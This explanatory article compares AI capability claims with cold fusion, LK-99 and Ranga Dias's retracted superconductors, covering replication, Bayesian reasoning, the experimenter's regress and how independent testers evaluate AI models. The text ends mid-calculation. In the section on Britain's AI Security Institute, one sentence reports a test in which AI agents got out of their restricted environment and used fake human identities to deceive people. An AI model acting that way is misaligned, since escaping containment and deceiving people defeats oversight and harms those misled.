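# Are AI capabilities like cold fusion? Independent measurement and wide use compared with unreplicated scientific claims

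## What does the comparison between AI and cold fusion claim?

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in a tabletop apparatus at room temperature. Other experimenters could not reproduce this "cold fusion", and Saeta and Schaffer report in *What is the current scientific thinking on cold fusion?* that most scientists no longer consider the effect real. In 2023 a South Korean team announced LK-99, a material that supposedly conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature, and other laboratories could not confirm that either. Both episodes now serve as warnings about exciting announcements, and a sceptic can extend the warning to artificial intelligence (AI). The dispute is mostly about large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn patterns from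 huge quantities of text and then write prose or computer code on request.

### The argument and the reply

As a line of reasoning, the sceptic's argument goes like this:

1. Sensational claims in science usually fail once other laboratories check them.
2. The claims that companies and researchers make for AI are sensational.
3. An outsider who cannot check a claim directly should judge it by how claims of that kind have usually turned out.
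4. Outsiders should therefore discount what they hear about AI.

This argument relies on a base rate, the share of similar claims that turned out to be true. It appeals to outsiders because they can use it without knowing anything about AI. Its weak point is the choice of similar claims, and AI's own history arguably supports the sceptic better than physics does. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM, describes decades of disappointment as programs that were impressive on toy problems in the laboratory failed on practical ones. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how funders cut their support after the ALPAC report of 1966 in the United States and the Lighthill report of 1973 in Britain, both of which found that results fell well short of the enthusiasm.

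The usual reply also has steps:

1. Cold fusion and LK-99 fell because independent groups could not get the claimed result.
2. More than a billion people use AI systems, and outside organisations measure what the systems can do.
3. AI has therefore passed the check that cold fusion failed.
4. So outsiders should go by the measurements and stop going by the record of failed sensations.

The reply doesn't dispute the sceptic's opening premise that most sensational claims fail, which may well be true. But that base rate is a substitute for evidence about the particular case, and it becomes only a starting point once such evidence exists. The conclusion then depends on whether the measurements are independent and whether they measure what is in dispute.

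### The terms

*Replication* means that an independent group repeats a test and gets the claimed result. In physics the second group normally builds its own apparatus, but in AI it usually tests the developer's own system, over the internet or by downloading it, because few groups can afford to build a rival. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million just to train GPT-4, according to Communications of the ACM. So a replication in AI typically confirms that a system performs as advertised, but not the developer's account of how it came to perform that way.

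AI claims can fail this check. In September 2024 a developer launched a model called Reflection 70B and made big promises about its performance. Artificial Analysis, a platform that compares AI models, found that it scored below LLaMA-3.1-70B, the model it was supposedly built from (The Decoder, 2024). The developer blamed a fault in uploading the model's files, and later apologised.

A *capability* is what an AI system can do on a defined task under stated conditions. In the blogger Pellon's formula, the system performs task X better than baseline Y, under conditions Z, on metric M. Having a capability in this sense implies nothing about understanding or consciousness, or about how the system would do on a different task.

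A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SWE-bench, for example, gives models real problems from public software projects and counts how many they solve. A *third-party evaluation* is a test run by someone other than the system's developer. The evaluator may still use the developer's questions or settings, which makes the evaluation less independent than it looks.

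*Deployment* is the release of a system for ordinary use outside the developer's lab. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. For example, a chatbot can write a letter requesting a refund, while an agent might find the receipt, fill in the shop's form and send it. Agents are harder to measure because their results depend on the tools and time the tester allows as well as on the model.

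### Why independence matters

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the word "independent" matters. Suppose only one sensational claim in a hundred is true, so the odds that a new one is true are 1 to 99. Suppose also that a laboratory test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 10% of the time when there is no effect. A positive result is then eight times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not (80 divided by 10). Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a positive result therefore multiplies the odds by 8.

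| Evidence so far | Odds that the effect is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One positive test | 8 to 99 | about 7.5% |
| Two independent positives | 64 to 99 | about 39% |
| Three independent positives | 512 to 99 | about 84% |
| Three positives that share one flaw | 8 to 99 | about 7.5% |

In the last row, all three laboratories use the same faulty thermometer, so their results always agree. The second and third results would match the first whether or not the effect is real, so they add no evidence. Most real cases fall somewhere between the bottom two rows, and an outsider who sees only "three laboratories confirmed it" cannot tell where.

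Something close to the bottom row has happened in AI research. McGreivy (2025), in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, looked at work on partial differential equations, which physicists use for heat, fluids and much else. Dozens of papers had claimed that AI methods solved these equations faster than standard methods, in some cases a million times faster. McGreivy found that a large majority of the comparisons were unfair, and that the advantage usually disappeared against the best conventional methods. The positive results were weaker evidence than they had looked, because most of them shared the same flaw.

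The same caution applies to the billion users mentioned in the reply. If they all judge a chatbot by how fluent it sounds, their judgments are closer to a single test than to a billion independent ones.

### Four claims inside the word "hype"

The paper *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. The definition is usable, but in ordinary argument people use "hype" to express at least four different doubts.

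One claim is that *the effect exists*, meaning that the system does the task at the stated level. Cold fusion failed on this claim, so nobody had to settle whether it was useful or profitable.

Another claim is that the effect *is useful*, meaning that it saves more time or money than its errors and running costs use up. A system can score well on a benchmark and still be useless to a hospital that has to check every line of its output.

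People may also doubt that *the investment will pay off*, which is a separate question from whether the technology works. Pellon cites Britain's railway mania, a bubble that burst in 1847. Hundreds of companies failed, yet by 1860 the country had more than 10,000 miles of working track. Concorde flew well but lost money. Communications of the ACM predicts that investors in AI will be disappointed even if the technology works as promised. It points to Cisco, a maker of networking equipment that was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, when investors were right about the internet but overpaid for shares.

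Finally, there are *the forecasts*, such as predictions that AI will soon outdo people at everything, cure all disease, or kill everyone. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw company leaders' statements about imminent human-level AI as marketing spin.

Independent measurement and wide use are direct evidence about whether AI capabilities are real. They are partial evidence about usefulness, since people rarely keep using a tool that does nothing for them, though they may misjudge what it does. They provide almost no evidence about investment returns. Most of the forecasts require AI to work, but showing that it works falls far short of proving them.

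Much of the disagreement comes from people answering a different doubt from the one raised. Within a few paragraphs of *When the bubble bursts*, the science writer Philip Ball discusses overvalued shares, the claim that human-level AI is imminent, and the poor returns of businesses that adopted AI. Ball flatly rejects the claim about human-level AI but calls AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, helpful to science. Citing benchmark scores would not answer these doubts. A later column, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), criticizes forecasts, including both an Anthropic engineer's estimate of the chance of human extinction and the hope that AI will end all disease in a decade or so. Ball does take seriously dangers such as fraud and deepfakes, which exist only because the systems work.

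### Who has made the comparison, and who has answered it

Pellon asks whether AI fits "the cold-fusion pattern" in response to an essay by the writer Cory Doctorow, who argues that AI is mainly a financial bubble and that grand claims for it are fraudulent. Pellon accepts most of the financial argument but says that whether AI investment is a bubble and whether AI systems work are separate questions that need separate evidence. Pellon then names three differences between cold fusion and technologies like railways and the internet. For railways and the internet, people had demonstrated the capability before the investment mania, early successes suggested wider application, and parties with no financial stake got the same results. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers, similarly discusses valuations, test scores, past hype cycles and timelines under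 separate headings.

Pellon's list is sensible, but Pellon compiled it by looking back at technologies whose outcomes we already know. Pellon acknowledges this and gives a second list of heavily promoted failures, including nuclear-powered aircraft and Google Glass. The marks on the first list also apply to one claim at a time. "AI" is a family of systems, and evidence for one system does little to support claims about another.

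*AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, by the computational biologist Steven Salzberg, criticizes AI models that learn from DNA sequences and that, their makers say, can predict the effect of virtually any mutation in the human genome. Salzberg grants that chatbots write useful code; ChatGPT produced in seconds a short program that would have taken Salzberg half an hour. But Salzberg compares the claims about DNA models to homeopathy and acupuncture. Salzberg argues that they are implausible, because heart cells and brain cells carry identical DNA and behave quite differently, and that nobody has independently verified the predictions. Salzberg also calls the claims largely unfalsifiable, since no one will test billions of mutations. That seems too strong, because a laboratory could test a random sample of a few hundred and get a fair estimate of how often the model is right. Still, a billion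 chatbot users are no evidence about a DNA model, so the wide use of chatbots doesn't support claims about "AI" in general.

Bender makes a different and stronger claim than the others. Bender's article for an Oxford encyclopedia of science and technology studies argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. In this account, it was a marketing term from the start, when John McCarthy and colleagues needed a label for a funding proposal in the 1950s. Sellers now apply it to chess programs, face recognition, translation and chatbots, so one product's success improves the reputation of the rest. This criticism fits Salzberg's case well but chatbots less well, because Bender also holds that the systems are all purpose-built, whereas a single chatbot now converses, summarises and writes programs.

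When Bender calls AI a "parlor trick", she means that chatbots only manipulate the form of language and users imagine a mind behind it. An early example is ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966 that turned a user's statements back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum was shocked when a secretary asked for privacy while talking to it. Bender argues that we have to imagine a mind behind words to make sense of them, and that we do so by reflex even when there is none. Today's chatbots are more complex than ELIZA, but on her account users respond to them in the same way.

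If that is right, popularity proves little, since people took to ELIZA as well. Bender doesn't accept benchmark scores as proof either. She argues in a footnote that claims of "capabilities" merely extrapolate from performance on particular finite test sets, and remain unsupported without a theory of how the system beats chance. Her alternative explanation for apparent reasoning is that the system models which words tend to follow which, and the testers read reasoning into the output.

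The demand for a theory is too strict. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone could explain how. The worry about extrapolation is more serious, because we can't infer from a score on a thousand questions alone how a system will do on the next thousand, or in a job that only resembles them. The parlor trick explains people's impressions of AI much better than it explains results that something other than a reader can check. For example, whether a computer program runs doesn't depend on what mind the user imagines behind it. Bender also cites a lack of evidence that AI systems are reliable, but relies for this on a 2022 survey of documented failures, which is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

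Bender accepts that AI systems produce the text, but denies that it is what people take it for. This is not really the cold fusion argument, because sceptics of cold fusion denied that there was any excess heat. Repeating the same benchmark in more laboratories would not answer Bender's objection. Better-designed tests might, and Bender calls for systems to face severe testing before anyone uses them.

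Huw Price (2022), a philosopher of science and co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, draws the most sustained link between cold fusion and AI, but takes the opposite lesson from it in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*. In 2017 the centre held a workshop on scientific "mavericks", with speakers on AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. Price argues that cold fusion fell into a "reputation trap". The subject became so disreputable that scientists risked their own standing by looking at new evidence, so hardly anyone looked. When wrongly dismissing a claim could be disastrous, Price thinks it should be investigated even if it is unlikely to be true, and he suggests a threshold of 5% probability for cold fusion. In the invented example, a single positive test already passes that threshold. Price (2023) later objected to similarly dismissive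 press coverage, including a Washington Post article that called the danger from AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

This is an argument for investigating, not for believing, and Price's own bets show the difference. Price bet on Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor. Two reports by Swedish and Italian physicists found large amounts of excess heat. But the physicists tested a device that Rossi had provided, so their agreement was weaker evidence than two separate replications would have been. In 2019 three judges, all physicists, ruled that neither Rossi nor a second company had shown that the effect was more likely than not to be real.

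Price also argues that the failures to replicate in 1989 were only provisional, as such failures always are, so later positive reports deserved a hearing. That is true, but provisional evidence can still be strong. With the same invented test, the result is negative 20% of the time if the effect is real and 90% of the time if it isn't, so each independent failure cuts the odds that the effect is real to a little over a fifth of their previous value. Three failures would lower the probability of a claim from 7.5% to about 0.09%.

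## How did the claims of cold fusion and room-temperature superconductors fail?

Other laboratories generally failed to reproduce cold fusion, although several reported success. With LK-99, the claimed room-temperature superconductor, other laboratories saw much the same readings as the South Korean team, then found that something other than superconductivity was causing them.

### What Fleischmann and Pons measured

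Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel one another, so fusion in stars and hydrogen bombs takes temperatures of millions of degrees. Fleischmann and Pons hoped that a metal could bring the nuclei together without that heat. Palladium absorbs hundreds of times its own volume of hydrogen. They put a palladium electrode in heavy water, which contains deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron) in place of ordinary hydrogen. They then ran a current for weeks so that deuterium built up inside the metal.

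The cell sat in a calorimeter, a vessel for measuring heat. Most of the time the heat coming out matched the power going in, and the cell stayed at about 30 °C. But in some runs the temperature jumped to about 50 °C and stayed there for two days or more with no change in the input. Fleischmann and Pons calculated that the heat output exceeded the input power by roughly 10–20%, and argued that no chemical reaction could supply so much heat.

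Excess heat is calculated by subtraction, so an error in any term carries into the result. Suppose a cell runs at 5 volts and 1 amp, drawing 5 watts. About 1.5 watts go into splitting heavy water into deuterium and oxygen gas. If all the gas escapes, the remaining 3.5 watts should appear as heat. But if a third of it recombines inside the cell, it releases another 0.5 watts, which an experimenter who assumes that all the gas escaped will mistake for excess heat equal to 10% of the input. Fleischmann and Pons assumed that recombination was negligible. Critics also worried about hot spots in the liquid and the lack of control experiments.

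### The missing neutrons

If the heat came from fusion, the cells should also have been producing something much easier to detect. Two deuterium nuclei can fuse in three ways, with energies given here in millions of electronvolts (MeV), the usual unit for nuclear reactions:

- About half the time they produce helium-3 and a neutron, releasing 3.3 MeV.
- About half the time they produce tritium (hydrogen with two extra neutrons) and a proton, releasing 4.0 MeV.
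- About one time in a million they produce helium-4 and a gamma ray, releasing 24 MeV.

An average fusion therefore releases about 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt of heat takes about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, and since half of them produce a neutron, each watt should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Radiation on that scale would have killed everyone in the room. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, repeats a 1989 joke that called the absence of deaths the "dead-graduate-student problem". Fleischmann and Pons reported about 4,000 neutrons a second, roughly a billion times too few for the heat they claimed. Even that count was doubtful, because the gamma-ray signal they published as evidence of the neutrons lacked a feature that real gamma rays leave in a detector.

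Supporters answered that fusion inside palladium might take the rare helium-4 route, which makes no neutrons. The metal would then have to make that route millions of times more likely and also suppress the gamma rays it normally produces, since nobody had seen any. A panel that reviewed the claims for the US Department of Energy in 1989 knew of no way for this to happen. The reaction takes place over distances about 10,000 times smaller than an atom, so the palladium atoms are far away by comparison. The panel also pointed out that deuterium nuclei are further apart in palladium, at least 0.17 nanometres, than in an ordinary molecule of deuterium gas, where they are 0.074 nanometres apart.

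### What other laboratories found

The first reports were encouraging. On 10 April 1989, a group at Texas A&M University announced excess heat, and Georgia Tech reported detecting neutrons. Georgia Tech withdrew its claim three days later, after discovering that its detector gave false readings when it got warm. The Texas group found bad wiring in its thermometers. Others at Texas A&M reported tritium, but one of them, Kevin Wolf, eventually concluded that the palladium had contained tritium from the start. At Stanford, Robert Huggins measured more heat from heavy water than from ordinary water, which he used as a control, but the difference was about one degree and could have come from chemical differences between the two liquids.

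Meanwhile, researchers at MIT, Caltech and Harwell in England, and a Yale group working at Brookhaven, found no evidence of fusion. At a physics meeting in Baltimore on 1 May, less than six weeks after the announcement, eight of the nine leading speakers declared the claim dead. The physicist Michael Salamon and nine colleagues looked for radiation from Pons and Fleischmann's own cells in Utah and reported in March 1990 that they had found none. A lawyer representing the two chemists demanded that Salamon's group retract the paper, and later apologised.

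Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, think cold fusion was rejected too quickly. (Price is the philosopher who wrote about the "reputation trap", and the other two work on a government-funded project in the field.) They argue that most of the 1989 experiments were not replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published essential details such as how to prepare the palladium. They also point out that the pair claimed excess heat in only 10–20% of their electrodes, whereas MIT's well-known failed attempt tested just one. Finally, they cite Michael McKubre, a leading cold fusion researcher, who knew of only one team that had tried to copy the original apparatus exactly. That team reported excess heat in 1996.

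The complaint about missing details is fair, but Fleischmann and Pons were responsible for much of what was missing. The same complaint also weakens the early positive reports, which came from similarly improvised set-ups.

Later failures are harder to explain away, because the people involved wanted the effect to be real and had years to find it. The state of Utah put $4.5 million into a National Cold Fusion Institute, which closed in 1991 without finding excess heat. From 1992 Fleischmann and Pons, who had made the original claim, worked at a laboratory in France funded by Toyota, which gave up on cold fusion in 1998 after spending millions. Japan's trade ministry spent $20 million between 1992 and 1997, and the programme's director, who had once promoted cold fusion, admitted that they could not achieve what was originally claimed.

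### The official reviews

The Department of Energy's 1989 panel listed five experiments that had found excess heat and thirteen that had not. It concluded that there was no convincing evidence of a useful energy source or of a nuclear process. It opposed special funding but supported modest grants for careful experiments, and it said it could not categorically disprove every claim.

A second review, in 2004, was slightly more favorable to cold fusion than people tend to remember. The eighteen reviewers split about evenly on whether the experiments had produced excess heat, and a third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions had occurred. But most of them, including some who accepted that there was excess heat, said the effect was not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade of work. This is a bad sign because a real effect usually becomes clearer with better instruments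 and more practice. The department's overall conclusion was similar to the one it reached in 1989.

Google funded a new investigation of cold fusion. The chemist Curtis Berlinguette recalls in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that about 30 scientists at several institutions began the work in 2015 and kept it quiet until they had results. Their paper, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), reported no evidence of the effect. It also said that nobody had yet properly created the conditions supporters call for, because it is so difficult to load enough deuterium into palladium. Two years later the US energy research agency ARPA-E noted that the field still had no widely accepted experiment that would work on demand. It then put about $10 million into eight projects and asked them to prioritize looking for nuclear products over heat.

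### Fusion in metals since 2025

Some of this work has since produced results, but they don't vindicate cold fusion. Physicists have known since 1934 that firing deuterium at a target containing deuterium causes a little fusion. Berlinguette's group did this with a palladium target while using electrolysis to push more deuterium in from the other side. The electrolysis raised the number of neutrons by 15%. According to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025), the apparatus yields less than a ten-billionth of the energy it consumes.

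In July 2026, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues reported in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* that they had fired much slower deuterium at palladium and titanium foils. Standard theory predicts that the fusion rate should fall exponentially as the beam slows down. Instead, it levelled off below about 2,000 electronvolts, and at the lowest energy it was more than 10¹⁸ times the rate calculated for bare nuclei. The ratio is so large partly because the calculated rate is almost zero. At the weakest settings, the signal was about one proton every ten hours, or 15 times the background of 0.007 counts an hour, in runs of 12 to 24 hours.

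The preprint *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) reports a similar levelling-off, which makes a fluke less likely. But in that experiment the effect began at quite different energies in palladium and titanium, while Karahadian and colleagues found that it began at about the same energy in both.

So the idea that a metal can alter fusion rates is respectable again, at least for nuclei that arrive in a beam. The 1989 claim was that electrolysis alone could produce fusion. Karahadian and colleagues also tested this by switching off the beam and leaving the electrolysis on, and they detected nothing above background. Even their slowest deuterium had about 10,000 times the typical energy of an atom at room temperature. They say that fusion in solids is not at present relevant to energy production. Berkeley Lab (2026) describes using a related technique to make a radiation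 source that users could switch on and off.

### LK-99

A superconductor carries electric current with zero resistance, so no energy turns into heat, and it expels magnetic fields from its interior. Known superconductors need either extreme cold or very high pressure. One that worked at room temperature and normal air pressure would be worth a great deal of money.

On 22 July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea posted two preprints claiming to have made a room-temperature superconductor. They heated lanarkite, a mineral of lead and sulphur, with copper phosphide to make a lead compound containing some copper. The recipe was simple enough for any materials laboratory to try, and some amateurs tried it too. The team reported that the compound's resistance dropped sharply when it cooled to about 105 °C, and released a video of a flake partly floating above a magnet.

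One ingredient of LK-99 contains sulphur and the other contains copper, so the reaction also makes copper sulphide, Cu₂S. The chemist Prashant Jain pointed out that copper sulphide changes its crystal structure at 104 °C, almost exactly the temperature at which the resistance of LK-99 had dropped. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S* (Zhu and colleagues, August 2023) measured copper sulphide by itself. Its resistance fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at the transition, which can look like a fall to zero on a graph scaled to the higher value. The transition temperature also differed by 13 degrees between warming and cooling, which is typical of a structural change but would be odd in a superconductor.

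*Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) reports the most complete test. The researchers followed the published recipe closely and reproduced the odd electrical and magnetic behaviour. They found the same behaviour in pure copper sulphide, but not in a sample of LK-99 without copper sulphide. That sample's resistivity (resistance adjusted for size and shape) was more than 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, over 10¹⁶ times that of copper wire, so it was an insulator, not a superconductor.

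*The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) reported that washing out the copper sulphide left a semiconductor that magnets weakly repel. Researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew pure single crystals, which were transparent and insulating. A group at Peking University made flakes that half-floated like the sample in the video because they were weakly magnetic in the same way as iron. The survey in *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) found that no experiment had reproduced superconductivity at room temperature.

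The South Korean team had probably measured a real drop in resistance, but they misinterpreted it. Other researchers exposed the mistake by reproducing the drop. If nobody had reproduced it, the argument might have lasted much longer.

### Ranga Dias and the missing data

In 2020, the University of Rochester physicist Ranga Dias and his colleagues reported in Nature that a material superconducted at about 15 °C, though only at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Critics who suspected that the team had manipulated the magnetic measurements asked for the raw data and waited more than a year for it. Nature retracted the paper in 2022 because of how the team had processed that data.

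In March 2023 Dias announced another material, which he said superconducted at about 21 °C and a much lower pressure. Groups that made their own version saw no superconductivity, and few could get an original sample. One outside team reported a drop in resistance in a sample from Rochester, but that test had the same weakness as the tests of Rossi's reactor, because the claimant supplied what was tested. Eight of the paper's eleven authors then asked Nature to retract it, and the journal did so that November. An investigation by the university concluded in 2024 that Dias had committed research misconduct, which he denies.

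### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins identified a difficulty with replication that he called the experimenter's regress:

1. To find out whether a disputed effect exists, scientists need a competent experiment.
2. To find out whether an experiment is competent, they check whether it gives the right result.
3. But the right result depends on whether the effect exists, which is what they were trying to find out.

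A believer can therefore blame any failed replication on the replicator. Collins studied the dispute over Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with large metal bars. According to Collins's page at Cardiff University, a scientist who looked for the waves and saw nothing could conclude either that there were none or that he lacked the skill to detect them. In Collins's view, the results alone never settled the matter. The argument ended around 1975 because Richard Garwin, and then others, were willing to flatly reject Weber's claim in print, though Weber's supporters never accepted their conclusion.

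Cold fusion fits this description well. Norman Ramsey, a Nobel laureate on the 1989 panel, threatened to resign unless its report opened with a preamble he had drafted. The preamble conceded that any good experiment that found nothing "can be discounted as merely not working for unknown reasons". New Energy Times' *Beaudette failed experiments*, a passage from a sympathetic book, blames the failures on a factor the experimenters had not controlled, and asks why the prestige of MIT or Caltech should make their negative results correct. Messinger and colleagues say the Google programme only approximated the old experiments.

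The regress also affects what can be concluded from the panel's tally of five positive results and thirteen negative ones, assuming for simplicity that all eighteen were independent. If an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 10% of the time, as in the invented example used earlier, the tally cuts the odds that cold fusion is real by a factor of more than 9,000. If even a good cell works only 15% of the time, in line with what Fleischmann and Pons claimed, and the false positive rate stays at 10%, the same tally raises those odds by a factor of about 3.6.

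| If the effect is real, an experiment detects it | Each positive multiplies the odds by | Each negative multiplies them by | All eighteen results together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 8 | 0.22 | divide the odds by about 9,500 |
| 15% of the time | 1.5 | 0.94 | multiply the odds by about 3.6 |

The same results now count slightly in favour of cold fusion, so Norton is right that the tally could not have been the main reason for rejecting it. A believer can explain away almost any number of failures by lowering the expected success rate. But successes then provide almost no evidence either, because a real effect that appears 15% of the time looks much like an error that appears 10% of the time.

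Blaming the replicator is sometimes justified. Norton describes how Dayton Miller, a respected physicist, repeated a famous experiment in the 1920s and got a result that contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity. Einstein privately blamed temperature changes in the apparatus. Others could test this explanation, and a 1955 reanalysis of Miller's data found that the positive readings were associated with variations in temperature.

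Cold fusion's supporters had an excuse of this better kind. In 1993 researchers reported that excess heat almost always appeared once the palladium held more than 85 deuterium atoms for every 100 palladium atoms. If so, anyone who reached that level should have been able to produce the heat fairly reliably. The level is hard to reach, which may excuse some of the failures, but nearly three decades later ARPA-E could still find no experiment that worked on demand.

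The neutron objection avoids the regress entirely. It compares two numbers that Fleischmann and Pons had reported themselves, so nobody could blame the discrepancy on a replicator's mistakes. It relies on nuclear physics that thousands of earlier experiments had tested. Supporters can still reject that physics, and some do, but they then have to suppose a new nuclear process for which there is no other good evidence.

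Collins would put more weight on reputation. In an interview quoted by the cold fusion advocate Jed Rothwell, Collins says that failed replication was not enough to debunk cold fusion, and that scientists also had to agree that Pons and Fleischmann were the wrong people for the job. Reputation surely mattered, and an editor at Nature wondered in print whether some "unrestrained mockery" would have ended the subject sooner. But the neutrons would still have been missing even if Fleischmann and Pons had been nuclear physicists.

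LK-99's defenders could not easily say that the teams that refuted it lacked skill, because those teams had produced the drop in resistance themselves. The Dias papers were discredited mainly because of problems with their data, and whether others could repeat the experiment mattered less.

### What the episodes had in common

| | Cold fusion | LK-99 | Dias's superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could others produce the effect on demand? | No | The drop in resistance, yes; superconductivity, no | No |
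| What could outsiders get? | An incomplete method | The full recipe, but not the original sample | Raw data after a long delay; few samples |
| What explained the results better? | Errors in measuring heat; faulty detectors; contamination | Copper sulphide; ordinary magnetism | Manipulated data, according to the university's investigators |
| Is there a working product? | No, after 37 years | No | No |

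No one could produce the claimed effects on demand, which most clearly separates these cases from startling claims that turned out to be true, such as those of high-temperature superconductivity in 1986 and 1987. Norton gives another example, the discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. In 1984 the medical journal the Lancet could find no reviewer who believed it. Another laboratory then repeated the work with similar results, and within about three years groups from Peru to China had found the same bacterium in patients with inflamed stomachs.

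Access to the experimental details mainly affected how long the argument lasted. LK-99 had a public recipe, and it stopped being a serious claim within weeks. The argument over cold fusion, where details were missing and there were worries about patents, has lasted for decades. Honest companies also keep secrets, so secrecy is not evidence that a claim is false, but it gives outsiders less reason to believe the claim.

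After 37 years, the lack of a cold fusion product is considerable evidence against the claim, though it meant little in the first year. People had strong motives to build a cold fusion heater, and Toyota and the Japanese government paid them to try.

The point that applies most directly to AI is that a replicated result can have a rival explanation. Other groups reproduced the LK-99 reading and showed that it came from something other than superconductivity, although the common reply to the sceptic assumes that they could not reproduce it. Similarly, every laboratory could get the same score from an AI system, and the score might still come from answers that the system had seen in training.

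## Who tests AI systems independently, and do they confirm developers' figures?

Several organisations now test AI systems they did not build. For models on general release, their scores are mostly within a few points of the developer's when they use the same settings. Some scores have differed widely, and most of the differences with a known cause came from testing a different version of the model or running it with different surrounding software.

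### The main testers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, runs benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. It tests most models several times on each benchmark and publishes its settings and, for some tests, every answer a model gave. It only publishes results for models it can run itself, so it can't report on models that companies keep for internal use. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, including about $48 million since 2022 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. But it also lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

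OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that the group did not explain this arrangement clearly enough. OpenAI saw many of the problems and solutions before it announced a record score, according to The Decoder. Epoch held back a separate set of problems, and OpenAI promised verbally not to train its models on the rest.

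The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games. Its donors include AI companies, five of which sponsored the latest version of its test. ARC Prize says that sponsors cannot influence what it tests or delay the results, and that staff with a stake in a company take no part in decisions about that company. A panel of academics reviews the policy but not each result. The foundation keeps its test puzzles off the public internet, but to test a developer's model it has to send the puzzles to that developer's computers, and it relies on agreements that developers will not keep copies.

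Artificial Analysis, the company that found Reflection 70B's low scores, sells research and testing services to businesses. It combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, which developers quote even when a competitor scores higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, listed Astra at 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, studies what AI agents can do and what risks they pose. Its best-known measure is the length of task an agent can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR has better access than most testers. For a report in the first half of 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and confidential information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

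Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, sometimes before their release. Such tests carry risks, and Techdirt describes one in which AI agents got out of their restricted environment, created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. The institute's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, under an earlier name, to test their models before release.

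University groups usually have no more access than a paying customer, and much of their work examines the tests themselves. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, warns that the most capable models are now among the least transparent.

Most of these testers depend on AI companies for money, access or both. This matters much more when only one outsider has seen the model than when the model is on public sale, because rival testers can buy access to a public model and expose a false score.

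### How an evaluation works

Suppose an outside group wants to test a new model on 500 programming tasks, the size of a widely used version of SWE-bench.

To test a model, the group can usually buy access through the developer's API, which lets the group's software send requests to the model. If the developer has published the model's files, the group can also rent it from a hosting company. The choice of host can greatly affect the results. Epoch AI ran the same models through different hosts and found that some returned errors or cut answers short, and that one ignored the setting for how much reasoning the model should do. If the group marks those answers wrong, it will underestimate the model.

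Next, the group chooses a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness alone changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The group must also limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can use. On FrontierMath, Epoch allows up to a million per problem and makes the model submit an answer once it has used 660,000.

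The group then runs the tasks, each in its own copy of the relevant software. The computer used can affect the results. Anthropic found a gap of 6 points between the best and worst equipped set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents work through a computer's command line. Some tasks may not run at all, and OpenAI once reported results on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because of technical trouble.

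Scoring is usually automatic. For programming tasks, the group runs checks on the model's code. For multiple-choice questions, a program looks for the chosen letter in the reply and can miss a correct answer if it's in the wrong format. One model scored 15% in Epoch's runs of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, although random guessing among the four options would average 25%.

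Finally, the group should report its uncertainty. Say the model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. If the tasks are like a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, the standard error is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

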